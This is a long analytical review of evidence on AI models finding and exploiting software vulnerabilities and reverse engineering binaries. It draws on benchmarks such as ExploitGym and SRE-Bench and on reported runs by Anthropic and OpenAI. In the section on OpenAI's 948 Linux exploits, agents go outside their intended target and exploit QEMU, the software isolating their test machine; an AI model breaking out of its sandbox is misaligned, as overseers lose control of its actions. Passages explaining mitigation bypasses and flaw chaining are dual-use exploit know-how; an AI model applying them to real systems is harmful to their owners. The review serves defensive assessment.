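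AISLE had isolated the relevant code for the small models, so they did not have to search for the flaws. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models received hints and a description of the vulnerability to look for.

False alarms hardly matter when a model checks one isolated piece of code, but they can ruin a search of a whole project, which takes thousands of checks, almost all of them on code that has no flaw. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that AISLE's models had 18 true positives out of 18, but also 12 false positives out of 18.

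Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, one of them flawed. A model with those error rates would report the flawed function and about 666 sound ones. Its recall would be 100% and its precision about 0.15%, so a reviewer would have to read two-thirds of the project. The false-positive rate on ordinary code may be lower, especially if the 18 trials used patched versions of the flawed code, which look almost identical to the original.

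Fort answers that the scaffold should do the searching. Ordinary software can divide a project into pieces, ask a cheap model about each one, and pass the answers on to further checks. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes Fort's comparison of cheap models to "a thousand adequate detectives", who can cover the whole project and so catch more than a single genius working from hunches. More attempts also produce more false alarms, as in Heelan's repeated runs of o3, so the strategy depends on how well the checks remove them.

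AISLE then built a scanner on this principle. Before searching for new flaws, the company tested it with six models on known vulnerabilities, including the FreeBSD flaw, and on patched code, where it should report nothing. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes some of the open-weight models as surprisingly good at both. This answers much of the objection about isolated code. But developers can adjust a scanner until it finds a flaw they already know about, which they can't do for an unknown flaw.

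flyingpenguin also reports a replication by Niels Provos, the engineer who had added the faulty TCP code to OpenBSD in 1998. Using a scaffold of his own with two public Claude models and the open-weight model GLM 5.1, Provos found the TCP flaw again, and also found new zero-days, which are stronger evidence than the rediscovery.

The best evidence that outsiders can find the same flaws as Anthropic comes from cases where they did so independently. VulnCheck noted that AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL vulnerability well before Anthropic reported it. The 18 findings that maintainers had already patched also support this, although people may have found some of those without AI.

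flyingpenguin disputes that the FreeBSD flaw was a discovery at all. FreeBSD had taken the code from elsewhere in 2008 without a fix that MIT had made to its own copy in 2007, so Mythos Preview could have seen the repaired version in training. If so, the flaw was still a zero-day, because FreeBSD's developers did not know about it, and spotting a fix that one project made and another missed is useful work. But it is a weaker sign of original discovery than the OpenBSD flaw, for which nobody has pointed to an earlier fix.

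### One flaw in curl

A program that other AI tools have already searched is a harder test. curl, a tool and software library for transferring data over the internet, is one of the world's most heavily audited projects, and its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they received results from Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms among the model's results. Garrity classes three of the four as false reports and the other as a bug with no effect on security.

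The same model could produce both one correct report in five and the 90.6% in Anthropic's sample, because precision depends on how many flaws earlier searches have left behind. A search that always raises four false alarms has a precision of 91% if the program contains 40 flaws that the model can find, and 20% if it contains only one. Four false alarms are also little work for a maintainer, and Epoch AI notes that curl's maintainers remarked on how few there were.

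Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. But at the end of June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that curl had recently disclosed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them discovered by AISLE. Mythos Preview missed any of these that were already in the code it examined.

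### More discovery or more spending

Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the June count across the whole catalogue was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement.

Either a better model or a larger search with the old ones would produce such a rise. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. Epoch AI therefore concluded in June 2026 that the gain in discovery on a fixed budget was unclear, whereas the gain in writing exploits was clear. It thought Mythos Preview was better at discovery mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. Both improvements help in practice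 when human review is the slowest step.

A fair test would give two models the same code and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues came close in an internal test on about a thousand open-source projects, running each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest type and about 100 of the next type. Mythos Preview caused 595 across the two types, more than twice as many as either. Its runs may have cost more, and not every crash is a vulnerability. Still, higher spending is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

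Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier, but Anthropic did not give a budget for either search. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It called Mythos Preview "a real step forward" but said that a like-for-like comparison with earlier models was difficult.

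In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. The public evidence does not support so firm a denial. Other models have found many of the same flaws, but a better model may find them in fewer attempts and with fewer false positives.

### What public and open-weight models have done since

By mid-2026, cheaper models had also become competent at basic tasks. The security company Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models, and all completed its vulnerability research tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026). A year earlier, 55% had failed. Scanning also became cheaper. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported that, in a test by the network company Cisco, scanning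 500 repositories cost less than $1 with its small Antares models and more than $100 with GPT-5.5. These prices do not measure how well the models found flaws.

Results depend heavily on how the scaffold filters a model's answers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos Preview and two other advanced models on its products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company taught the models about the code they were searching. Cisco tested a scaffold with six advanced models and human guidance, and reported a false positive rate below 3% over 1.8 billion lines of code.

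The most detailed comparison, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a real open-source program that passes requests to language models. The program's source code was public, but the flaws found in it had not been published, so no model could have memorised a description of them.

Their scaffold used simple text patterns to select about 150 suspicious files. A model investigated these files, then reviewed its findings in a separate session and discarded those it no longer judged to be real. A later review merged duplicates, compared the remaining findings with the source code and tried to demonstrate them on an isolated copy. Each combination ran twice, and together the runs found 265 distinct security flaws. The table gives averages per run for nine of the 24 combinations.

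| Model | Confirmed flaws | False reports | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April build | 69 | 26.3% | $1.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August build | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
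| Gemma 4 (31B) | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

The August build of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, had the highest precision of the 24 tested, with 94.5% of its reports true. But it found only 50 flaws per run, about 19% of the 265, while GLM-5.3 found 121. The 94.5% also covers only the reports that the model kept after reviewing its own work. Across all the models, 680 of the 1,232 reports rejected in such reviews were true, although many of these duplicated findings that the model had kept. The April build of DeepSeek V4 Pro found more flaws than the August build, but its rate of false reports was nearly five times as high, so the later build may be more precise partly because it is more cautious.

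No model came close to finding all 265 flaws. GLM-5.3 found 160 (60%) in its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. This partly supports Fort's argument, because a group of inexpensive models can find flaws that the best single model misses.

The weakest models also gained most from a better scaffold. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions call each other. Gemma went from finding 13 flaws per run to 25.5, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 80. The detailed instructions alone helped all four models in this experiment, but adding the map helped only Gemma further.

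Scores were much lower on *VulnGym* (2026), a test in which agents search whole repositories with read-only tools. The best result on its hard cases was 22.58%, by the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The same model scored 9.68% in a different scaffold. These percentages are consistent with a set of 31 cases, so the model probably succeeded on seven in one scaffold and three in the other, too few to rank the scaffolds with confidence.

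Galea Curmi and Wilde chose a much easier target than OpenBSD or curl, since almost any competent search would find security flaws in a program that has at least 265 of them. They did not test Mythos Preview, so their results show how many flaws cheaper models can find in ordinary software, but not whether those models would match Mythos Preview on code that experts have searched for decades.

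## From a flaw to a working exploit

A sanitizer can confirm that a program wrote outside its buffer, but in normal use such a write often only crashes the program. A crash is enough to take a server offline, as with the OpenBSD flaw. Taking control of the machine is much harder, because the attacker has to influence what the program writes and where, so that it keeps running and does something its owner never allowed. Operating systems and browsers have several mitigations against this, and an exploit that works with them switched off may fail on an ordinary computer.

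### Mitigations, and why attackers chain flaws

When one function calls another, the program stores the address to return to in an area of memory called the stack, close to the called function's data. If the called function writes past the end of a buffer there, the extra data can overwrite the return address, letting whoever supplied the data choose which code runs next.

Stack protection guards the return address. The compiler places a secret random number between the buffer and the address, and the function checks the number before it returns. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the number, so the program stops itself and the attacker gets only a crash.

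Most systems also block code from running in memory that a program can write to, so an attacker cannot just send in new code and run it. Attackers get around this by stringing together short pieces of code that the program already contains, but they need to know where those pieces are. Address randomisation moves code and data to new positions each time the program or kernel starts, so an address that worked on the attacker's machine will almost certainly be wrong on the victim's.

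Sandboxing limits the damage an attacker can do after taking control of a program. A browser runs a web page's code in a separate process that cannot freely open the user's files or start other programs. An attacker who hijacks this process still needs another flaw, in the rest of the browser or in the operating system, to reach anything valuable.

A single flaw usually gives an attacker only one forbidden ability, such as reading the kernel's memory or writing to it. With address randomisation on, the attacker usually has to read the memory layout first and then write to the right place. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview chaining two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. In one case, the model used one flaw to defeat address randomisation, another to read an important data structure, and a third to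 write to memory that the kernel had already released.

Flaws are harder to rate one at a time because attackers can chain them. A leak that reveals only a memory address looks minor, but it may let an attacker exploit a write flaw that someone else found and could not use.

### Firefox without its sandbox

In its clearest measurement of exploit writing, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox. In several hundred attempts on Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs a page's program code, the model produced a working exploit only twice. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one exploit that the model wrote.

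When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register, a small store for values the processor is working on, but fell a step short of running code of its choice. The test starts from 50 groups of crashes, so the model must have exploited some groups several times, and the 181 exploits do not represent 181 different flaws.

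The target was a stand-in for the process in which Firefox runs a page's code. It lacked the sandbox and the browser's other defence-in-depth mitigations, and Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws. The experiment therefore shows a very large improvement at one stage of a browser attack but provides no evidence about the remaining stages.

Carlini and colleagues report complete attacks on browsers. In one, a victim would only have to visit a web page for the attacker to be able to write to the operating system's kernel. Mythos Preview found the initial flaws and chained them without help, but the researchers worked with the model to add the sandbox escape and the kernel exploit. They published only fingerprints of their browser exploits because the flaws were unpatched, so outsiders could not check how much of the work the researchers did.

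### The crash ladder

In Anthropic's internal test at roughly 7,000 entry points to open-source projects, the models had to find flaws as well as exploit them, whereas the Firefox test supplied the flaws. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over which instructions the program runs next).

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 3 only once and never went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

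Mythos Preview thus took complete control in about one run in 700, with roughly 60 low-level crashes for every such success. Large counts of flaws can therefore mislead, because most of those flaws will never give anyone control of a machine. But each entry point had only one run, and a determined attacker could make hundreds. Complete control of ten programs is also serious if any of them is widely used.

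### Why FreeBSD fell and Linux held

The mitigations around a flaw can affect the outcome of an attack more than the flaw itself. Mythos Preview's exploit for FreeBSD's file server let anyone on the internet take full control of the machine without logging in. The flaw was a textbook stack overflow, in which the server copied up to 400 bytes from a network request into a space with room for 96. After several hours of scanning hundreds of kernel files, the model had found the flaw and built a working exploit, with no human help beyond the initial request. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

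Stack protection failed to stop the attack because FreeBSD's developers had compiled the kernel with a weaker version, which protects only functions that contain arrays of characters. The programmers had declared this buffer as an array of integers, so the compiler left it unprotected. FreeBSD also did not randomise the kernel's position in memory, so the attacker needed no second flaw to find usable code. The server rejected requests that lacked a valid identifier, but Mythos Preview found that the server would give unauthenticated clients most of the information needed to create one.

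Linux was a much harder target. Mythos Preview found a number of memory flaws in its kernel, many of which an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. In all of the model's successful Linux exploits, the attacker already had an account on the machine, which makes it possible to call far more of the kernel's functions and to try again after a failure.

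The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the FreeBSD exploit is one success that the team chose to publish, while the Linux result covers a whole search. It still suggests that an attacker with a capable model would probably do better searching many programs for a path that the usual mitigations do not cover than attacking the best-defended system directly. Old software and programs built with outdated compiler settings are obvious places to look. Defenders can look there too, and the repair is sometimes easy. A stricter setting of the same compiler option protects arrays of any type, and it covers flaws that nobody has found yet.

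### ExploitGym

Measuring exploitation separately from discovery requires many known flaws and a reliable way to tell whether an exploit worked. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) assembles 898 real vulnerabilities for this purpose: 520 from 161 ordinary open-source projects, 185 from V8 (the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser) and 193 from the Linux kernel. University researchers designed the test, and colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments.

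For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a short description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has two hours to attack a separate running copy of the program, which holds a secret that only code with forbidden privileges can read. The attempt succeeds only if the agent reads the secret and a second AI agent, after examining the record of the attempt, decides that the exploit used the intended flaw. Two experts labelled 58 attempts to check these decisions. Of the two judging agents, one agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

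Wang and colleagues ran the main test, published in May 2026, with mitigations switched off. They then repeated the successful tasks with standard mitigations on, including address randomisation and, for V8, a barrier that limits which memory a corrupted object can reach.

| Model | Exploits with mitigations off, out of 898 | Still successful with mitigations on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
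| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |

With the mitigations on, the share of all the flaws that the best model could exploit fell from 17% to 5%. The models that did better without mitigations also kept a larger share of their exploits, which suggests that they could adapt an attack instead of repeating a standard recipe. Some of the surviving exploits guessed the few parts of an address that remained unknown, and others learned addresses from side channels.

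The mitigations weakened some attacks more than others. Mythos Preview's V8 exploits fell from 38 to 17, while its exploits for ordinary programs fell from 107 to 25. GPT-5.5 did best on the Linux kernel, where it exploited 22 flaws without the mitigations and 8 with them. Even the harder V8 setting is easier than attacking Chrome, because the target is the engine alone, not a complete browser.

A crash report may reveal little about how dangerous a flaw is, as one of GPT-5.4's successes shows. The agent started with a five-line input that triggered an internal check in a developers' version of V8 but caused only a harmless error message in the release version. It worked out the underlying mistake, found another way to trigger it that corrupted memory, and eventually ran its own code. The exploit failed when Wang and colleagues switched the mitigations back on.

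The scores probably understate what the models could do with more attempts or time. Each model had one attempt per task, and when Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes. Some failures were also unrelated to skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because it classed the flaw as unexploitable. That classification may sometimes have been right, since nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable.

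The rule that only exploits of the intended flaw count also lowers the scores. Mythos Preview read the secret in 226 tasks but used a different flaw in 69 of them. GPT-5.5 read it in 210 and used a different flaw in 90. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw in nearby code. Sometimes it had given up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for a new one. The stricter count is right for a defender assessing how dangerous a particular flaw is, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

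Newer models score much higher. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers and reported that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). These scores can be compared with the May results only if the time limit, mitigations and counting rule were the same. The counting rule alone could make a large difference, since GPT-5.5's score would rise from 13% to 23% if every captured secret counted. The gain from GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber is firmer evidence of progress than a comparison with the May results.

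The May test also shows that an outsider may not get the performance a benchmark measures. Wang and colleagues had special access that turned off the companies' safety filters. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used a tool. However, the researchers used their ordinary prompts and did not try to disguise the request, as an attacker might. A provider's filters also cannot restrain an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer.

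### From a public patch to an exploit

ExploitGym's agents start from a known flaw, much like an attacker who works from a patch. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues tested this on Linux by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory flaws that were reported in 2024 and 2025 and since fixed. They asked the model to pick those that looked exploitable, and it chose 40. For each one, it then tried to write an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, using other flaws as well where necessary. More than half of these attempts succeeded.

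One of the exploits the team described in detail began with a flaw that let an attacker flip single bits in a limited region of kernel memory. The automatic tool that found the flaw classified it as an illegal read, because the tool reports the first forbidden access and the write came later. Someone who judged the flaw by that report would have underrated it. Another exploit began with a flaw that only let the model read memory, so the model used a second known flaw to gain control. The whole process took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a skilled researcher would have needed days to weeks for each such exploit in the past.

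The team chose the two examples that best displayed the model's abilities, and both require a network administration permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. Compiling the kernel with different settings would probably break the exploits, so an attacker would have to adapt them to each version of Linux, though an agent that can write such an exploit in a day can presumably do much of that work.

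When exploits can be written this quickly, delays in installing a public fix become more dangerous. The fix for Copy Fail, for example, was public for four weeks before Theori published the details. An attacker who needed only a day to work backwards from the patch to an exploit could have used nearly all of that time.

Before disclosure, though, an attacker has to notice that a particular change fixes a vulnerability. The Linux kernel changes constantly, and developers do not always label security fixes. Mythos Preview did not have to identify the fixes, because the team gave it each flaw's catalogue number and the change that fixed it. The test therefore reflects an attacker's position after disclosure better than in the weeks before it. It also does not measure how soon real attacks follow disclosure, which depends on attackers' choices as well as their tools.

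### OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits

The largest demonstration so far combined discovery and exploitation. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for flaws, wrote exploits and proposed patches. The pipeline used GPT-6 Cyber, which was unreleased at the time.

OpenAI's agents first selected security-relevant parts of the Linux kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 2.8 million lines or 7% of its code, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), a report on the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU. Other agents looked for flaws in this code and tried to reproduce each one on an isolated machine. When they succeeded, further agents attempted an exploit and wrote a patch. Security researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before OpenAI reported them to the kernel's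 maintainers.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a running system | 1,724 |
| Flaws with an exploit that gives full control | 948 |
| Exploits that leak protected information | 291 |

The agents used 55% of the reproduced flaws to take full control of the machine. That rate is far above any result in the May ExploitGym test, but these agents had chosen code likely to contain exploitable flaws, whereas ExploitGym assigns flaws to agents.

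The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploitable flaws, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The figure includes the failed attempts and the patches but not the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output. Developing a successful exploit once a flaw had been found cost much less, and LINUX.ORG.RU reports an average of $359. Competitions pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Prizes also have to reward scarce skill, so they do not measure what an exploit costs to make, but the difference suggests how much that skill may lose in value.

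In July 2026, a similar run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had produced exploits for 166 flaws at a cost of about $514,000, or roughly $3,100 each. In October, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much and got exploits for 5.7 times as many flaws. Higher spending explains part of the increase, but the cost per exploit also fell by more than half. Bot Mutiny reports that both models used the same scaffold, so the lower cost probably came mainly from the model.

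All 948 exploits require the attacker to already have access to the machine as an ordinary user. The attacker could be a student with an account on a university server, or an outsider who has hijacked a web service and can run programs under its account. Unlike the FreeBSD exploit, none of them lets a stranger in from the internet, but an intruder who has got in some other way can use them for the next step of the attack.

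The exploits worked on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its mitigations on, including address randomisation and processor features that stop the kernel from mistakenly running or accessing an ordinary program's memory. In April, Carlini and colleagues had expected language models to weaken mitigations that only make an attack tedious, but not hard barriers, among which they named address randomisation. OpenAI's results make that distinction look doubtful for an attacker who already has an account on a Linux machine. Address randomisation is a hard barrier only while leaks are scarce, and the same run produced 291 exploits that leak information.

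According to The Hacker News, the agents also used at least ten exploitation techniques that OpenAI believes are new. New techniques matter because defenders design mitigations partly around the ones they know. In one case described by OpenNET, the agents went outside their intended target. An attempt to exploit the kernel kept crashing, and an agent traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, the software that isolated the test machine. Another agent then wrote an exploit for QEMU.

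Restricting what ordinary users can reach in the kernel was a much stronger defence. Google's kernelCTF competition uses a hardened version of Linux that exposes less of the kernel. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's exploits for full control worked there, along with 25 that leak information. The 21 are about 2% of the 948, so an administrator who switches off unneeded kernel features may block most such attacks without waiting for patches. But 21 is also nearly as many as the 26 exploits for full control that the competition had received in all of 2026.

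## Reverse engineering programs without their source code

OpenAI's agents could read the Linux kernel's source code, but much of the software that attackers target is released without it. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46.5% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws come from vendors that do not release source code. Malware developers rarely publish theirs either, so analysts have to work from the machine code.

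### What compilation throws away

This short function in the C language calculates the average price of the items in a shop order:

```c
/* Average price per item, or 0 if the order is empty */
int average_price(struct order *o) {
    if (o->item_count == 0)
        return 0;
    return o->total_cents / o->item_count;
}
```

A processor doesn't need any of the names. The compiler drops the comment and replaces `total_cents` with its location, the four bytes that start 8 bytes into the record. It replaces `item_count` with the four bytes that start 12 bytes in, and turns the `if` into a jump. The compiler may also copy the whole function into every place that calls it, leaving no separate function. If the maker strips the binary, the name `average_price` disappears too.

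Disassembly turns the bytes back into instructions such as "load", "divide" and "jump if zero", which is a fairly mechanical step. A decompiler then works out which instructions belong together and rebuilds the conditions and expressions:

```c
int FUN_00101180(long param_1) {
    if (*(int *)(param_1 + 0xc) == 0)
        return 0;
    return *(int *)(param_1 + 8) / *(int *)(param_1 + 0xc);
}
```

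The decompiler has recovered the logic (0xc is 12 in hexadecimal), but the function's name is only its address, and the fields still appear as distances. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three decompilers on 3,873 Windows functions. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, named the field in 2% of such memory accesses. Two commercial tools, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro, did so in 9% and 14%.

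An AI model can suggest the missing names and comments. For a function that divides one number by another and checks for zero, it might suggest the name `average_price`. But a function that divides a distance by a number of hours would compile to the same machine code, so the model has to infer the meaning from the rest of the program, for instance from a caller that prints a currency sign next to the result. If the name is wrong, the code is just as easy to read, and nothing inside the function reveals the mistake.

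### Four measures of success

Compiling reconstructed code is the easiest way to check it, but success proves little. If a model swapped the two fields in the division above, the code would still compile and look sensible.

A stricter test is whether the reconstruction behaves like the original. Testers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results, but they learn nothing about inputs they didn't try. A version of `average_price` without the check for an empty order would pass every test that didn't include an empty order. Mistakes like this are especially harmful in a search for vulnerabilities, because many vulnerabilities are missing checks. The reconstruction can show a flaw that the original doesn't have if the model leaves out a check, or hide a real flaw if the model adds a check.

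Reconstructed code can also help a person understand the program faster, even if it doesn't compile. Only a test with people can measure this, because good names in the code help an analyst work faster, while plausible but wrong ones mislead.

Finally, an agent can find a real flaw, which it must demonstrate on the original program. It may do this after understanding only a small part of the code.

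Many decompiling benchmarks measure none of these directly. Spence and colleagues point out that these benchmarks score how well a system recovers names, types or source text, and that an agent may correctly infer what a program does without recovering any of its original names.

### Trained decompilers and general agents

Some developers train models specially for this work. Kim and colleagues mention LLM4Decompile, which turns disassembled code into source code, and DeGPT, which simplifies a decompiler's output and adds names and comments. Small specialised models can run on an analyst's own computer, which helps organisations that cannot upload secret binaries to a cloud service.

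A general agent uses an ordinary decompiler to translate machine code into readable code. It opens the binary in a tool such as Ghidra or IDA Pro, reads one function, follows the calls to others, and may run the program in a debugger to test what it has inferred. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes such agents as compensating for "missing structure" by combining a model's reasoning with established tools.

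Anthropic's method first reconstructs a closed-source program's source code, then searches that code for vulnerabilities. This let Carlini and colleagues run Mythos Preview on the program many times, as they had on open-source projects. Comparing the findings with the original binary guards against errors caused by checks that the reconstruction added or left out.

### Encryption puzzles and human experts

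A capture-the-flag puzzle contains a secret string, the flag, that a solver can usually recover only by understanding the program. According to *Reveree* (2026), such puzzles have become a standard substitute for real reverse engineering in tests of AI agents.

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 432 of these puzzles, all built around encryption. Each program encrypts the user's input and accepts it only if the result matches a stored value. The agent has to identify the cipher, extract the key and work backwards to the accepted input. The team programmed 48 standard ciphers by hand, each with three insecure ways of handling the key, and compiled every version at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, they also disguised the tables of numbers by which analysts recognise many ciphers. A conventional tool that looks for these tables identified 20 of the 48 ciphers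 before the disguise and one afterwards.

Agents received the binary and Ghidra's version of the code. They could earn 25 points for each of four tasks: naming the cipher, extracting the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and recovering the flag. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 64 points, counting its best of three attempts, and recovered the flag in 59% of the puzzles. A team of three human experts working without AI scored 92.

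The experts' true lead was probably larger, because they attempted only the hardest version of each cipher, and only once, while GPT-5.4's score of 64 is an average over all three difficulty levels. But the experts had two hours per puzzle and could look anything up online, while the models had at most 30 rounds of tool use.

When the models failed to identify a cipher, they tended to name a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered AES, the most common standard, 306 times. The same naming problem appeared in the shop example, but here a grader had the correct answers to check against.

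AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also compares models with people by estimating how long an expert would need for each task in a suite of short, self-contained problems, then tracking the length of the tasks that models can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so the suite can no longer measure further progress well. These results are less informative about reverse engineering than CREBench's because the suite also tests web attacks, cryptography and other skills. AISI also cautions that the time a task takes a person doesn't always match how hard it is for a model.

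### Large programs, obfuscation and firmware

The programs in CREBench average only 526 lines. Spence and colleagues built a more realistic test, SRE-Bench, and spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs of about 17,000 lines each. The team included university researchers and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The programs are network software, games, file compressors, imitation malware and firmware (the software built into a device). The team compiled them with different settings and protections to produce 262 binaries, each with six tasks that can be graded automatically.

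A side experiment shows why the team put in so much work. They compared two models on the same compression task, using three programs that they had each compiled in eight ways.

| Program | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Average cost | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 |
| The public program gzip with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 |
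| New, full size | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 |

Both models easily handled small or familiar programs, so high scores on such programs are poor evidence of how well the models would do on unfamiliar commercial software.

In the main test, each model had up to six hours per binary, with its provider's safety filters on. In the last column below, every binary without a gradable result counts as a failure, as in Vals AI's SRE-Bench ranking.

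| Model | Binaries with a gradable result | All six tasks solved | Share of all 262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 2 | 1% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the binaries for which it produced a gradable result, but it often refused to work on the others. With filters off and no spending limit, it solved 88% on the first attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts. The 99.2% figure overstates how well it would do in practice, because an analyst with an unknown program has no grader to identify the correct attempt. On 69 of the binaries, some of Astra's attempts were fully correct and others were not.

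Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse. In early 2026 a customer told Quarkslab, a French security company, that AI had made obfuscation pointless. Quarkslab gave AI agents a series of increasingly protected programs and concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either".

In SRE-Bench, protections that defeated most of the models barely lowered the score of the best one, GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's team wrote 44 protections, including some that keep code encrypted until shortly before it runs and others that react to a debugger. On otherwise identical binaries, protection cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. Astra's fell by only 0.10, although its cost per point was one and a half times as high. These averages exclude refusals, which could distort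 Astra's figure.

Removing function names had a similar effect. Astra lost nothing, but the four weakest models lost between 50% and 71% of their score, which suggests that they had relied more on the names than on the code.

The firmware results cover only six binaries, too few to support much of a conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol completed every task on them, Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.67 out of six and Fable 5.1 averaged 1.67, while Astra had no gradable results. The testers also supplied the firmware and an emulated device to try it on, whereas an analyst working with a real device often has to extract the firmware first and may have no description of the hardware it controls.

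### Hidden backdoors and invented evidence

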